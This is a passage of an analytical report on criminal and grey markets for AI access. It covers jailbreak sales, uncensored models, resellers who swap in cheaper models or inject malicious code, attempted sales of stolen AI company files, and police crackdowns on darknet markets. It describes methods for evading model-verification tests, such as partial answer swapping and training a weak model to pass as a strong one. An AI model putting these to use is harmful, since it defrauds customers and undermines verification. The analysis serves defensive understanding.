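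These buyers get most of a stolen model's value in its first weeks, so a free equivalent that arrives later replaces very little of it. The earlier calculation assumed a steady decline, so it would understate what they would pay for immediate delivery and overstate what they would pay three months later. These buyers also include states, which have the most money. Free copies could therefore destroy the market for jailbreaks and ordinary uncensored models without doing much to discourage the theft of a restricted one.

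## Can buyers and sellers trust each other?

A buyer who wants something no free model offers has to pay a stranger, who may deliver nothing. The four views of these markets differ first on how often traders solve this problem. If they rarely do, the open market stays small and full of fraud, as Herley and Florêncio argued. Free copies require almost no trust, a monthly subscription requires enough to risk about $100, and a private sale of stolen weights may require enough to risk $1 million.

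### When honesty pays

Economists have a simple condition for honest dealing where no court can enforce it. A seller who cheats gains an amount g today but loses the profit from all later trade. Suppose that trade would bring in a profit of π each month, and that δ is the chance that the seller is still trading a month later. The expected profit is πδ next month, πδ² the month after, and so on. These amounts add up to πδ/(1−δ), so honesty pays if

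g ≤ πδ/(1−δ)

A seller who makes $500 a month and has a 90% chance (δ) of lasting each further month can expect to earn another $4,500. That is more than enough to keep the seller honest in a $100 sale, but far too little in a $1 million sale of weights. At the same δ, a seller would have to earn about $111,000 a month to be worth trusting with $1 million. If δ falls to 50%, perhaps because police keep seizing the sites, the first seller's expected future earnings fall to $500.

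The formula assumes that customers always notice cheating and that a cheat never trades again, but neither assumption is safe online. If customers notice cheating a fraction q of the time, the expected loss from cheating is multiplied by q. A seller who can return under a new name loses only the cost of starting again. The gain can also be much larger than one sale, because a seller who plans to disappear can take money from every customer at once. If sixty customers have each paid $100 in advance, the seller can take $6,000, which is more than the $4,500 value of future trade.

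### A forum that records its deals

In June 2018 the administrators of Hack Forums added a system for recording deals. One member proposes a contract, and the other has 72 hours to accept it. Once both are satisfied, they mark the deal complete and can rate each other. Either can open a dispute instead, which makes the details public. *Turning Up the Dial* (Vu, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) studied 188,236 contracts from the system's first two years.

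The study divides the data into three periods. Contracts were optional until March 2019, when the administrators made them compulsory and threatened to close the accounts of members who avoided them. The third period began with the Covid-19 pandemic in March 2020. In the first month of compulsory contracts, members created 172% more of them than the month before and completed 73% more. Many of these deals would probably have happened outside the system anyway, so the jump does not measure growth in trade. The pandemic brought another short peak, but the mix of deals barely changed.

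The dispute rate is more informative. It had risen to between 2% and 3% of contracts in the last six months of the optional period, and fell back to about 1% after the change. Recording every deal may have discouraged cheating, but there was no similar forum without the rule for comparison. Members also became more secretive, with the public share of new contracts falling from about 45% at the start to about 10% after March 2019.

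The 1% dispute rate may understate how many deals were dishonest. Members completed only 43% of contracts, and another 40% ended as "incomplete" without a dispute. Some members probably forgot to mark a deal as finished, but others may have lost a few dollars and decided a public complaint was not worth the trouble.

Completed public contracts on Hack Forums averaged $85, and the largest was worth $9,861. Vu and colleagues checked 163 contracts listed at more than $1,000, confirmed the value of 82, and found a different, usually lower, value for 70. These contracts are therefore good evidence that strangers can trade goods worth around $85, which covers most jailbreaks and shared accounts, but they don't show whether strangers can trade goods worth a million dollars.

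New members faced what the study calls the cold start problem, in which they needed a record to find trading partners but could build one only by trading. Most of those who got past it began by swapping small amounts of currency, such as PayPal money for Bitcoin. Swaps suit newcomers because both sides can immediately check what they received. Members completed 70% of exchanges, compared with 33% of sales.

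Only 2.3% of the members who accepted their first contract in the second period belonged to a much more active group, with a median of 49 accepted contracts, compared with one for the rest. The typical newcomer was active for less than a day, so δ for an unknown seller is close to zero and buyers have good reason to be wary.

Trade was concentrated among members who already had a track record. About 5% of users took part in more than 70% of contracts. An established seller of stolen accounts who starts offering AI logins therefore has a large advantage over a new AI-focused seller.

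### What a good rating is worth

Darknet markets give a better measure of what a seller loses by cheating, because the collapse of one created a natural experiment. In March 2015 Evolution, then the largest market, stopped letting users withdraw bitcoin and blamed technical problems. Within a week the site was gone, and its operators had taken about $34 million from users. Sellers who moved to Agora, the other large market, had to open new accounts, so they lost their ratings even though they had done nothing wrong.

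*Dealing with Uncertainty* (Eschenbaum and Liebert, 2021) used public encryption keys to follow these sellers from one site to the other and compared their drug prices with those of other sellers. Before the closure, the most common rating among those who moved was 99.5% or higher. In the following month it was about 93%, which put them in the bottom 15%. Their prices fell for several weeks, to as much as 9% below what they would otherwise have charged, and recovered after about three months, which is about how long a new seller needs to earn a high rating.

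The average seller lost $4,800 in revenue. A cheat who returns under a new name would face a similar loss, so the rating system can keep a seller honest only when cheating would gain them less than that. Eschenbaum and Liebert also calculated that a seller whom buyers know to be good earns $1,650 a week more than one whose quality they don't yet know. Over twelve weeks that would come to almost $20,000, which is not fully consistent with the $4,800 loss. Both figures measure revenue rather than profit, so the real penalty is smaller. Only about a tenth of Evolution's sellers moved to Agora, and they were mostly the good ones.

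Buyers seem to read ratings sensibly. Janetos and Tilly (2017), in *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs*, found that ratings have little effect on price when based on a few reviews and a stronger effect when based on many. Bad sellers tend to leave before they collect many reviews. *How Cybersecurity Behaviors affect the Success of Darknet Drug Vendors* (2025) reviewed earlier research, which consistently linked high ratings to more sales, higher prices and longer careers.

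Sellers can sometimes take part of their record to a new market. Evolution's seller pages listed sales made on other darknet markets, according to *A large-scale longitudinal structured dataset of the dark web cryptomarket Evolution (2014-2015)* (2023). Where markets verify such claims, honest sellers who have to move lose less of their reputation. Someone who cheated buyers and then changed names cannot use the old record without revealing who they are.

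### When the operators steal

Darknet market operators provide escrow themselves and release the payment automatically if the buyer stays silent for a few weeks. Agora and other markets also offered to mediate disputes.

But operators have to pass the same test as sellers. With δ at 90%, Evolution's operators would have needed a profit of about $3.8 million a month for their future profits to outweigh stealing $34 million, and they are unlikely to have earned that much. Eschenbaum and Liebert cite a 2015 estimate by Soska and Christin that Silk Road, the first big darknet market, had sales of more than $100 million a year at its height. A market with sales of $100 million a year and a 5% commission would earn about $417,000 a month, which makes its future earnings worth $3.75 million.

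Exit scams, police raids and voluntary closures are all ordinary ways for these markets to end. It is hard to establish how often exit scams happen, because operators who run off with deposits can blame hackers or a technical fault. Users of Evolution, a market known for being stable and professional, had few warning signs before its exit scam.

Some darknet sellers avoid the danger by asking customers to "finalise early", or release the payment before the goods are sent. This leaves the operators less to steal, but the customer must again trust the seller. *Measuring the Demand Effects of Formal and Informal Communication* (2018) describes fines and bans for sellers who demand early payment without listing it as a condition.

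### Forums where convicted criminals traded

If fraud ruins some forums and not others, serious sellers should prefer the ones that control it. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep*, by Campobasso and colleagues, tested this on 23 forums. They searched every forum for 836 aliases of people charged with cybercrime between 2011 and 2021. They counted a forum as successful only if someone using one of those aliases had sold there the same kind of goods or services that led to the charges. For example, one alias belonged to a man who rented out servers to criminals, and the team found his advertisements on three forums.

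Campobasso and colleagues compared the nine forums that passed with the other 14 on 28 features, such as entry fees, escrow and rules about who can change a rating. The only feature that clearly separated the two groups by itself was a neutral mediator, meaning that the administrators who settle disputes do not trade on the forum (p = 0.017). As a group, features for choosing and controlling sellers, such as vetting them, charging them for seller status and banning scammers, were also more common on the successful forums (p = 0.032). The successful forums tended to be older and to have fewer posts.

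It makes sense that neutrality matters, because administrators who sell their own products can bury a rival's advertisement or rule against him in a dispute. Administrators whose income comes from fees and advertising earn more when everyone's trade goes well.

The statistics are weak, though, as the team acknowledges. If 25 unrelated features made no difference, at least one would still reach p = 0.017 about a third of the time. The team also recorded the features in 2022 and 2023, years after many of the crimes, and several forums had deleted posts by people who were later charged. The result is a reasonable guide to where a serious seller of AI access would go, but it cannot show that neutral mediators cause good trade.

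### Jailbreaks and uncensored models

Someone with a single jailbreak of a hosted model has almost no future sales to lose by cheating. If the developer has a 20% chance of blocking it each night, as in the earlier example, the chance that it still works after 30 days is about one in 800. Selling honestly makes sense only for someone who expects to find more jailbreaks and wants repeat customers.

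Buyers can also cheat, by keeping the text and demanding a refund, and most have no rating to protect. Renting access removes that risk for the seller. For customers, the safest rentals are those that charge small amounts often. A seller whose future sales are worth $4,500 has little reason to steal $10 from someone buying 100 messages. But at Xanthorox's advertised price of $2,500 a year, cheating two new customers would bring in more than those future sales are worth. In the test purchases in *Malla*, only the monthly rentals failed to arrive, which fits this reasoning, but there were very few purchases.

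Competition keeps the prices of uncensored models close to their running costs, so sellers have little profit to lose by cheating. Customers are also unlikely to notice if the chatbot runs on an older or smaller model than the seller promised. If only one customer in ten would notice, a seller with $4,500 in future profits at stake has an expected loss of only $450 from cheating.

### Resellers who deliver a cheaper model

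Anyone who resells access to a company's hosted model can tell the same lie, and in 2026 several teams measured how common it is. They studied the grey market and ordinary commercial resellers, not darknet sellers. Criminal resellers are unlikely to be more honest than these services, whose customers can often pay by card and ask for a refund.

In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise models by their answers and tried it on ten resellers. When they asked OpenAI's own service for GPT-5, the program recognised 97% of the answers as GPT-5. Among the nine resellers that offered the model, the share ranged from 13% to 97%. Four scored above 90%, though in a pure lemon market those four would have left.

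One of the four resellers charged 62.8% more for another model, GPT-4o, than its published prices implied. Its answers had mostly passed the test for that model too, so a reseller can supply the right model and still overcharge for it.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, covering 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that it usually answers correctly and that cheaper models often miss, and asked each question five times. Seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price gave noticeably different answers for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. The model one cheap reseller sold as Claude Opus 5 scored 41%, while the real one scored 100%.

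The gap between cheap and expensive resellers could still be due to chance (p = 0.07). Zhang and colleagues audited three grey-market services and found that price did not predict how far accuracy fell. One service charged the full official price for GPT-5, but its answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. A low price is probably a warning sign, but paying full price does not guarantee that buyers get the model advertised.

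Different answers do not prove that a reseller swapped the model, because the reseller may instead have added its own instructions or reduced the time the model spends on each question. When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 results changed, so a customer who checks once learns little about what the reseller will provide next month.

Resellers can also make cheating hard to spot by swapping only some of the answers. Wu and colleagues simulated this by mixing answers from cheaper models into those of GPT-6 Astra:

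| Share of answers swapped | Test notices GPT-6 Luna | Test notices Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 47% |
| 25% | 4% | 100% |
| 50% | 78% | 100% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

Suppose a reseller's future business is worth $4,500 to it, and it saves $300 by swapping a quarter of the answers for Luna's. With a 4% chance of discovery, the expected loss is $180, so cheating is profitable. Swapping half would save $600 but raise the expected loss to about $3,500. These chances of discovery apply only if customers run the test, and few will. *API-TAIL* (2026), which proposes another test, also treats small swaps as the hard case because they save money and leave most answers unchanged.

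A better test, described in *KBF* (2026), compares a reseller's answers with the official ones, including the mistakes that a model makes consistently. It caught all 155 substitutions that mattered financially and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. But the test requires access to the official service, and many people use resellers because they lack that access. Some resellers now display "model verification passed" badges, which anyone can copy for free.

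Customers also have trouble punishing a reseller they catch cheating. Zhang and colleagues found that anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services they identified. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the team finished writing. If that took about six months, δ was roughly 96% a month, which is high enough to support honest trade if customers could see what they were getting.

A reseller can do worse than swap models, because everything a customer types and everything the model sends back passes through the reseller's computers. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) cites a study that found some of 428 such services inserting malicious code into the model's instructions to other programs. One service took money from a cryptocurrency wallet that the researchers had set up. Wu and colleagues found no inserted code in 3,332 answers, but their simple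 requests gave a thief nothing to steal. A reseller who can empty a customer's wallet has a far larger g than one who saves a few cents on each answer.

### Showing that stolen weights are genuine

Reputation helps least with stolen weights. A thief with one file to sell has no later trade to lose, so π is zero and no payment is safe. The buyer can also cheat by keeping the file and refusing to pay. Reputation helps more when the seller is an insider with lasting access, such as Peter Williams, because each side expects another deal.

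In July 2022, someone tried and failed to sell the stolen source code of spyware made for governments on one of the forums that Campobasso and colleagues studied. The price was an eight-digit sum in dollars. The seller posted screenshots of the manual and a price quotation from the company, but members were not convinced and wanted a large deposit first. One wrote that "even the most honest escrow would be tempted" by $50 million. A second forum banned the seller, who had wanted part of the money paid directly and the rest through escrow.

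The member's doubt about escrow was well founded. A guarantor who earns $20,000 a month and has a 95% chance of lasting each further month can expect to earn another $380,000. Traders can safely trust that guarantor with the payment for a crypter or a year of stolen logins, but not for a frontier model. Buyers of exploits pay in stages, which reduces how much either side can steal at once. This works less well for model weights, because part of the file is of little use and hard for the buyer to test.

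Before the buyer and seller can argue about payment, the seller has to show that the file is real. If the model is on public sale, the seller could fake a live demonstration by using an ordinary account. If the company has not released the model, a strong demonstration is more convincing, but the buyer has no official answers to compare it with. A sample of the file is not much better, because only the developer knows what the numbers in it should be.

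Sellers can also defeat tests that compare answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a method called GhostPrint, which trains a weaker model to pass for a stronger one. A fraudster could distil a copy of a famous model at home and sell it as the stolen original.

A cryptographic method called a *zero-knowledge proof* offers a partial answer. It lets someone prove that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026), a paper on checking AI bills, cites zkGPT, a system of this kind for language models. In principle, a seller could commit to one file and prove that certain answers came from it, but the buyer would still have to work out whether the file was the company's model or a good imitation. Producing such proofs also takes far more computing than running the model, which is a serious obstacle for frontier-scale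 models.

Checking is much easier once the buyer has the file. *API-TAIL* relies on being able to calculate, from a model's weights, how likely that model was to produce a given text. A buyer could run the same calculation on answers from the company's own service to see whether they match the file, but by then the seller has nothing left to withhold.

The two sides could instead meet and run the test on a computer that neither can secretly copy from. But the thief would have to meet a foreign intelligence agency or a criminal gang in person. An agency that has already recruited the thief can arrange such a meeting far more easily than strangers on a forum can.

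## What have stolen AI files fetched?

No sale of a frontier model's weights has been documented. The closest evidence about such a market comes from three offers in 2026, in which thieves advertised internal files from companies that build AI products or supply data for them. Three older offers of stolen software show how similar sales ended.

| Files on offer | Date | Asking price | Confirmed payment |
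|---|---|---|---|
| US government hacking tools | August 2016 | No minimum, but a target of 1 million bitcoin (over $500 million) | About 10 bitcoin |
| CD Projekt's game code | February 2021 | $1 million to $7 million | None |
| Electronic Arts' game code | June 2021 | $28 million | None |
| Mercor's data | Spring 2026 | Reportedly $1 million, without exclusivity | None |
| Mistral's code | May 2026 | $25,000, negotiable | None |
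| GitHub's code | May 2026 | At least $50,000, later $95,000 | None |

### Mistral

A group called TeamPCP steals programmers' passwords and keys by hiding malicious code in free software that they download. In May 2026, a forum account in its name offered to sell about 450 of Mistral's *repositories* (project folders that hold code and its history). According to Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack*, the archive was about 5 gigabytes and covered systems for training, testing and running models. The seller promised to sell to only one buyer, and to publish everything for free if nobody bought it within a week. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reported that Mistral could buy it too.

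The listing included no sample files. The seller told buyers to confirm its identity from notes left in the group's earlier attacks, which might show who was selling but not what was in the archive.

In a security notice, Mistral (2026) traced the incident to one developer's device and reported no effect on its wider infrastructure. It confirmed to reporters that the intruders had reached a system for managing code, but said the affected data was not part of its core repositories. The company had reason to play down the theft, and the seller had reason to exaggerate it. The five-gigabyte archive could hold a model of about 5 billion parameters at one byte each, so the thieves cannot have been selling any of Mistral's large models.

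No buyer has come forward. *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported that someone posted a new advertisement on 17 September, titled "Selling mistral.ai Source Code". Mistral denied any new intrusion, and *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) noted that the code looked a lot like the material from May. Mistral had closed a €3 billion funding round nine days before the advertisement (Deutscher, 2026, *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round*), so the seller may have been reusing old files while the company was in the news. If the files were the same, at least one copy still existed after the May offer. The group may have published or kept its copy, or a buyer may have resold one.

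### GitHub

On 19 May TeamPCP offered to sell about 4,000 internal repositories from GitHub, the Microsoft-owned company that makes the AI coding assistant Copilot. The repositories reportedly included Copilot projects. The Hacker News quoted the terms as "1 buyer and we shred the data on our end", with the data to be leaked for free if nobody bought it.

GitHub confirmed much more than Mistral did. GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) described the group's claim to have taken about 3,800 repositories as broadly consistent with the company's findings. GitHub believed the thieves had taken only internal repositories, though some contained excerpts from customers' support conversations.

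Sources disagree on whether $95,000 was the highest bid or the asking price. In *TeamPCP Interview Transcript*, Yalon interviews a member called T and adds a note that the group says its highest offer was $95,000. The Hacker News and Hackread's *GitHub Hacked* report $95,000 as the asking price. Both can be right if the group received a bid for that amount and made it the new minimum. A seller also gains by presenting an asking price as a bid, because it makes other buyers think they have competition.

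MITRE, a US research organisation that profiles hacking groups, lists selling leaked code among TeamPCP's activities. A sale of GitHub's files is therefore plausible, but nobody outside the group has confirmed that anyone paid for them.

### Mercor

Mercor hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies. At the end of March 2026, Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have taken 4 terabytes from it. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor confirmed a breach but did not answer questions about the gang's claims. Lapsus$ published samples, including what appeared to be internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems, so buyers had more evidence to assess than in the Mistral sale.

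Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports the $1 million price and compares it with the more than $1.5 million a day that Mercor pays its contractors. At that rate, the archive would cost about as much as 16 hours of their work. The comparison is useful only if the archive contained a good deal of finished training data, which Kannegieter acknowledges is unclear. Much of it may have been contractors' personal details, which a fraudster would want more than an AI developer.

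The listing later disappeared from the gang's website. Hackread's *AI Firm Mercor Confirms Breach as Hackers Claim 4TB of Stolen Data* suggested that the gang had found a buyer or that Mercor was negotiating with it, but stressed that neither was confirmed. If the offer was non-exclusive, the gang would have had no reason to remove the listing after a single sale. Talks with Mercor, or with a buyer who wanted the only copy, would explain the removal better.

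### Earlier auctions

The Shadow Brokers, who appeared in August 2016, had far more dangerous goods. They published some hacking tools, which experts soon linked to the US National Security Agency, and auctioned the password to an encrypted archive of others. The free tools worked, so buyers had good evidence that the group was genuine. But losing bidders would forfeit their money, and the winner would have to trust an anonymous thief to hand over the password.

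After several changes of plan, the group had collected around 10 bitcoin by January 2017, then worth less than $10,000. That April it published the password and then more tools for free. One of these tools, EternalBlue, helped the WannaCry ransomware spread to hundreds of thousands of computers in May. A stolen file can therefore be dangerous even if it sells for little.

CD Projekt, the maker of Cyberpunk 2077, refused to pay a ransom for stolen data in February 2021. The thieves then auctioned its code on the forum exploit.in, with an opening price of $1 million and a buy-now price of $7 million. They soon closed the auction, saying they had accepted an offer from outside the forum on condition that they sell no other copies. Some security researchers suspected that they had invented the buyer to save face. In June the company said it believed the stolen data was circulating online, so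 even a real buyer would have had exclusive access for only about four months.

The thieves who took code from Electronic Arts asked $28 million for it but found no buyer. They tried to make the company pay, failed, and published the files in July 2021. They said they had started with a stolen login they bought for $10.

### Why the price is so far below the cost

Investors valued Mistral at €12 billion in September 2025, according to The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026). That is roughly half a million times what TeamPCP asked for Mistral's code, but most of the company's value lies in things an archive cannot contain, such as staff, customers, computers and the legal right to use the code in public.

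A rival developer would already have its own training system, and replacing that code with Mistral's might cost more than it saved. It could borrow ideas from Mistral's system, but would have to hide where they came from. A game studio has the same problem with code stolen from Electronic Arts, since it could not openly sell a game built on it.

Hackers can also search source code for security flaws, or for passwords and keys that programmers left in it. GitHub began replacing its important secrets on the day it discovered the theft, starting with those that could do the most damage. It later replaced the key that customers use to check that its software updates are genuine. A buyer who took a week to negotiate would find many of the stolen keys useless, although flaws in the code might remain.

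TeamPCP itself was willing to pay for access. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) reports that in May the group offered $1,000 to whoever spread its malicious code most widely, and said it would pay much more for anything good the contestants found. Many criminals can use a working login, while only a few organisations could do much with Mistral's training code.

T also told Yalon that the group wanted money "as quickly as possible". Suppose a seller who searches for three months has a 20% chance of finding a buyer who will pay $300,000. The search is worth $60,000 on average, but a group that can rob another company next week may prefer $25,000 now. A low asking price can therefore reflect the seller's other opportunities as much as the value of the files.

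A thief can also accept far less than the goods cost to make, as Peter Williams did with his employer's hacking tools.

### What a promise to delete is worth

Exclusive sales should bring higher prices, but only if the buyer believes the seller will delete every other copy. Suppose a buyer values a sole copy at $500,000 and a shared one at $50,000, and thinks there is a 20% chance that the seller will keep the promise. The most the buyer should offer is

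0.2 × $500,000 + 0.8 × $50,000 = $140,000

In general, if a sole copy is worth E, a shared copy is worth S, and the chance of deletion is r, the offer is rE + (1 − r)S. Distrust costs an honest seller $360,000 in this example. If the buyer also thinks the files have a 50% chance of being genuine, the offer falls to $70,000.

A chance as low as 20% is plausible because several people can hold copies. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, described TeamPCP to Krebs as a community of peers rather than a structured gang. If five members have the files and each has a 72% chance of deleting them, the chance that all five do so is about 19%. The group also said in its GitHub post that it expected to retire soon, so it had little future trade to lose by breaking its promise.

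The seller can drop the promise instead. Three customers who each pay $50,000 for a shared copy bring in $150,000, slightly more than the $140,000 the one distrustful buyer would pay. Lapsus$ may have approached the Mercor sale this way. A dishonest seller can make even more by taking the $140,000 and then secretly selling shared copies, which is why the buyer offers so little.

A threat to publish the files for free lowers the offer further. Suppose the buyer is 80% sure that the seller will publish if nobody pays, and a public copy would be worth $30,000 to the buyer. Waiting is then worth $24,000, so the buyer should pay no more than $116,000. A buyer who doesn't care about exclusivity and values any copy at $30,000 should pay no more than $6,000. Many buyers would risk waiting, since the wait is only a week.

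### When the victim can pay

The same threat has the opposite effect on the company that lost the files. The company may pay to keep them from spreading, even though it gains nothing from another copy.

Suppose the stolen files spreading would cost the company $2 million, and there is a 50% chance of that without a threat. The company thinks there is a 20% chance that the thieves would keep a promise to delete the files, and expects that if they broke it, they would act as if nobody had paid. Payment then prevents an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.5 × $2 million, or $200,000. If the thieves make publication certain unless the company pays, that doubles to $400,000. The threat therefore gains the thieves $200,000 with the company, which is more than the $24,000 it loses them with the outside buyer.

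This may be why TeamPCP set deadlines that made little sense for an ordinary sale. The group insisted that the GitHub offer was not a ransom, and T said they were "not extortionists", but he also said GitHub could have matched the other offers. The Record's *GitHub confirms being hacked by TeamPCP, says customer data unaffected* called the offer thinly veiled extortion. T said the group had once encrypted victims' files for ransom, but stopped because theft alone earned as much in far less time.

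Making the stolen files less useful reduces what a company would be willing to pay. If replacing keys cuts the loss from $2 million to $200,000, paying is worth at most $40,000, even if the files would certainly leak otherwise. Some harm also happens before anyone negotiates. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days of the breach, and paying Lapsus$ could not undo that. Companies may have other reasons to refuse, such as fear that the same thieves will come back.

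If Mercor did pay, the amount would reflect how much it thought it could still lose, rather than what a rival developer would pay for the data. It would also be a poor guide to the price of weights.

### How weights differ

Model weights should be worth far more than an archive of Mistral's code because they are close to a finished product, while code and training data are only used to make one. The difference should be even larger because Mistral already gives away the weights of many of its models.

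Exclusivity also matters less for weights. If an intelligence agency values a sole copy at $500,000 and a shared one at $400,000, the same 20% chance that the thief deletes the original would lead to an offer of $420,000 rather than $140,000. The agency would care much more about whether the file was genuine than about whether the thief deleted the original.

The three 2026 offers are also connected. The same group advertised the Mistral and GitHub files, Lapsus$ joined the GitHub sale, and the Mercor breach began with software that TeamPCP had tampered with. The offers may therefore reflect the habits of a few people more than the market price of AI files.

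Public offers probably also leave out the most valuable goods. T told Yalon that the group usually published only "the quick hacks" under its own name. The group clearly had some income. Australian police charged an alleged member with dealing in criminal proceeds worth $100,000 or more, according to *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026). But the group also stole cryptocurrency and worked with extortion gangs, so the charge does not show that anyone bought code.

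The best evidence that private sales pay more comes from hacking tools. The Shadow Brokers collected less than $10,000 for theirs in public, while Williams received about $1.3 million from one broker in private. Other differences explain part of the gap. The Shadow Brokers' tools were several years old and publicly known to be stolen. Williams could offer newer tools and support to a buyer whose rivals did not know the tools were for sale.

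## Do police actions shrink these markets or move them?

Peter Williams went to prison, but his buyer had already resold some of the tools. Police actions against online markets are often limited in the same way, because they remove people and websites but leave the goods and the customers. If most of the trade starts again on other sites, the market has moved rather than shrunk, which criminologists call *displacement*.

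If police close sites that handle half of all sales, and 60% of those sales move elsewhere, total sales fall by 20%. In general, if the closed sites had a share s of the market and a fraction d of their sales moves, total sales fall by s(1 − d). That fraction usually grows as traders find new sites, so a one-month study will tend to show a larger effect than a one-year study. A raid can also scare people away from sites the police never touched, and then total sales fall by more than s(1 − d).

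### Closing drug markets

After the FBI closed Silk Road in October 2013, many of its dealers seemed to move to rival markets. Within six weeks, the number of dealers had doubled on Black Market Reloaded and more than quadrupled on Sheep. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, cite these figures but point out that growth on the surviving sites cannot show whether the trade as a whole grew or shrank.

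They therefore compared five markets before and after Operation Onymous. On 5 November 2014, police from the United States and 16 European countries closed three of the five (Silk Road 2, Hydra and Cloud-Nine) and arrested 17 people. Agora and Evolution stayed open. They used scraped pages covering the 41 weeks up to the operation and the 21 weeks after it, with customer reviews as a proxy for sales.

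Reviews fell for about nine weeks, even on the two markets that police had left alone. They began rising again in the first week of 2015 and soon passed their earlier peak. By March the number of active dealers had almost returned to its October high. Prices hardly changed, although economists would expect a crackdown to raise them as a tax would, because the remaining dealers would charge more for the extra risk. Dealers may have kept prices steady to keep customers, or quietly sent less of the drug for the same money.

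Few dealers from the closed markets were found on the surviving ones after Onymous, but this is weak evidence that fear of arrest drove them out of the trade. Of the dealers who had sold only on the closed markets, 6% were selling on Agora or Evolution four weeks later, and 8% after twelve weeks. Among dealers who had sold only on the surviving markets, the figures were 75% and 81%. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni matched accounts by name, so a dealer who returned under a new name counted as gone. And when Evolution's operators ran off with their customers' money in 2015, with no police involved, only about a tenth of its sellers reappeared on Agora.

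The scraped pages had so many gaps that Décary-Hétu and Giommoni ran no significance tests. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* reports such tests on a broader collection of almost 1,150 weekly snapshots of 39 markets. The number of sellers' names fell by 627 after Onymous (p = 0.014) and by 910 after Evolution closed (p < 0.001). Evolution had become the largest market by then, so the two events are not directly comparable, but dishonest operators like Evolution's can evidently disrupt this trade at least as much as a large police operation.

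### Running a market in secret

In 2017 Dutch police took over the Hansa market and ran it for 27 days while its users believed nothing had changed. Meanwhile, the FBI closed AlphaBay, a much larger market, without announcing it, and many AlphaBay users moved to Hansa. The Dutch police had switched off the encryption of private messages there, so they could read customers' addresses. According to Europol figures in *Crypto-market enforcement* (2018), the police watched about 1,000 transactions a day and collected 10,000 postal addresses. On 20 July they closed Hansa and announced what they had done.

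Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, looked for the effect on Dream Market, which became the largest site afterward. They searched for earlier accounts with the same name or encryption key as the 220 sellers who joined it in July and August. About half had sold on AlphaBay but not Hansa, 8% on both, and only 2% on Hansa alone. The remaining 40% had no earlier account they could find, and the number of these sellers rose just after the police announcement.

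Van Wegberg and Verburgh suspect that many of these apparent newcomers were experienced sellers who had given up their old names and ratings. A few left traces, such as a new encryption key registered with an old email address. Two thirds of the 131 sellers with a known past had kept the same name and key.

The idea is plausible, but Hansa was small, so few of its sellers would have appeared on Dream Market in any case. The study also does not report how many unknown sellers joined Dream Market in a normal month. The cost to sellers may have been modest too. Eschenbaum and Liebert estimate that losing a good rating cost a darknet seller about $4,800 in revenue. If all 89 or so newcomers were old sellers using new names, they lost roughly $430,000 in total.

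An ordinary closure does not force sellers to give up their old names. European police shut down Archetyp, a drug market with more than 17,000 listings, in June 2025. Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market* describes sellers reappearing within hours and using digital signatures to prove who they were. Sellers have much more reason to abandon their names when they think the police have read their messages.

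### Services that sell attacks

*Booters* are a closer parallel to rented AI. These websites sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic to knock it offline, and a month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20. Customers need little skill to use them, and many are teenagers who want to beat an opponent in an online game. Researchers can count the attacks, which makes booters the best-measured example of a criminal service under police pressure.

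In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) compared weekly attacks with the number expected from the season and the long-term trend. They counted attacks using a network of decoy computers that attackers try to exploit, and checked the results against the totals that booters publish about themselves. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis for two later waves of seizures, using four sets of attack records. The last column below multiplies the size of each drop in attacks by how long it lasted.

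| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration | Attacks prevented, in weeks of normal volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Police close Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| Police seize 49 web addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | Up to 6 weeks | Up to 2.4 |
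| Police seize 13 more, May 2023 | No clear effect | – | – |

The most effective action on this measure was a forum owner's decision, after a phone call from an FBI agent, to close the section where customers found and compared booters. Closing the largest booter achieved much less, and attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled afterwards, probably in revenge because Dutch police had led the operation.

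These estimates may overstate the effect of police actions. Collier and colleagues looked for unusual dips in the data and then matched them to known events, so some matches could be coincidences. Attacks also fell around Christmas 2021 in two of the four datasets that Vu and colleagues used, without any seizures to explain the drop. Vu and colleagues treat the drop in December 2022 as an upper limit on what the police achieved.

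Booter operators had prepared for seizures. After the 2018 action, one moved to an unused web address registered six months earlier, and the new site was among the world's million most visited within three days, according to *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019). In December 2022, 25 of the 48 seized services came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 services seized in May 2023 returned. Some operators gave customers extra days to make up for the interruption, which cost them little because 19 hours of a $20 subscription is worth about 50 cents.

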